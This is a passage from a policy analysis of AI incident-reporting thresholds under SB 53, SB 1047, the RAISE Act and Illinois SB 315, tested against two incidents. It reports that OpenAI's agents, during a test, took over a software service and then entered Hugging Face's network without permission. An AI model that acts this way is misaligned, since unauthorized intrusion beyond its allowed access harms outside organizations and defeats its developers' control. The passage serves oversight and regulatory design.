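A high threshold also limits the number of reports. If every loss of control were reportable, OpenAI alone would have to file more than 80 reports for the cases described in California's complaint. A small office could probably read that many. But AI companies often ban accounts for misuse, so a rule that covered every unauthorized use of a model might produce thousands of reports, which would make the serious cases easy to miss.

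Business groups have focused more on legal certainty. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet told legislators that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive, and that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. They also wanted a "brightline threshold" in the whistleblower rules, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Their complaint would be stronger against the first version of the RAISE Act, which gave a company three days to decide whether an event was "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk.

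A high threshold can still be unclear. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost between $349 million and $2.55 billion, depending on which losses count as property. A developer could find it easier to tell whether its agent had entered another company's network without permission than whether the resulting losses had passed $1 billion.

Supporters of a lower threshold want warnings to reach the state before a disaster. Wiener holds this view, as do Ziosi and colleagues, and OpenAI now accepts it for a narrow class of events. Newsom's working group on frontier models made the general case in June 2025, pointing out that governments learn from reports of malfunctions and "near misses" in other fields. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

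The dates of the Hugging Face intrusion allow a rough test of this argument. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role in the break-in within about a day of discovering it, so a 72-hour deadline starting at that discovery would have added little. An earlier report could have been more useful. If OpenAI had recognized the agents' takeover of its software service as a critical failure of controls when it shut the service down on July 5, the first RAISE Act would have required a report by July 8, three days before the break-in. California's 15-day limit would have made the report due on July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

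Even the earlier report might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's responders saw no need to stop the test in June, so they might well have seen no need to report it. SB 53 does not let the state halt a test, and nobody knew then that Hugging Face would be the target. Still, a legal duty to report would have given OpenAI's staff a reason to investigate further and tell their superiors.

Warnings may be more valuable to other developers. OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to look for intrusions by its own models. A confidential report to the state would not have had that effect unless officials passed the warning on. A lower threshold would therefore work much better with a quick way to warn other companies.

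If Anthropic detected GTG-1002's campaign on September 15, 2025, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have expired on September 18, eight weeks before the company published its report. State officials could have used that time to warn likely targets, although Anthropic says it had already notified the authorities and the affected organizations.

A law would probably work better with a high threshold for catastrophic risk and a low but concrete one for incidents. It could require developers to report whenever their model enters an outside organization's systems without permission and either takes or damages something. That would cover both incidents and avoid arguments about oversight or the value of stolen secrets. It would also cover many minor crimes by customers, so legislators might let developers report those together every few months and reserve the short deadline for models that acted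 without instructions.

### The two incidents under each definition

The table shows whether each event would count as a reportable incident, leaving aside whether the law was in force and whether the model was large enough. "Met" and "not met" mean the answer is fairly clear from the published facts.

| Definition | GTG-1002's campaign | Hugging Face intrusion | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
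| SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stand | Not met | Arguable | Human oversight for the first; "materialization" and deception for the second |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not met | Arguable | Same wording as California |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Arguable | Met | Evidence of increased risk, without any need for harm |
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Arguable | Met | Failure of controls, and a lower figure for critical harm |
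| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Arguable | Met | "Materialization" for the first; property damage from loss of control for the second |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Not met | Arguable | Only the category for model weights is broader |
| OpenAI's request, August 2026 | Not met | Met | Covers intrusions by models in training or evaluation |
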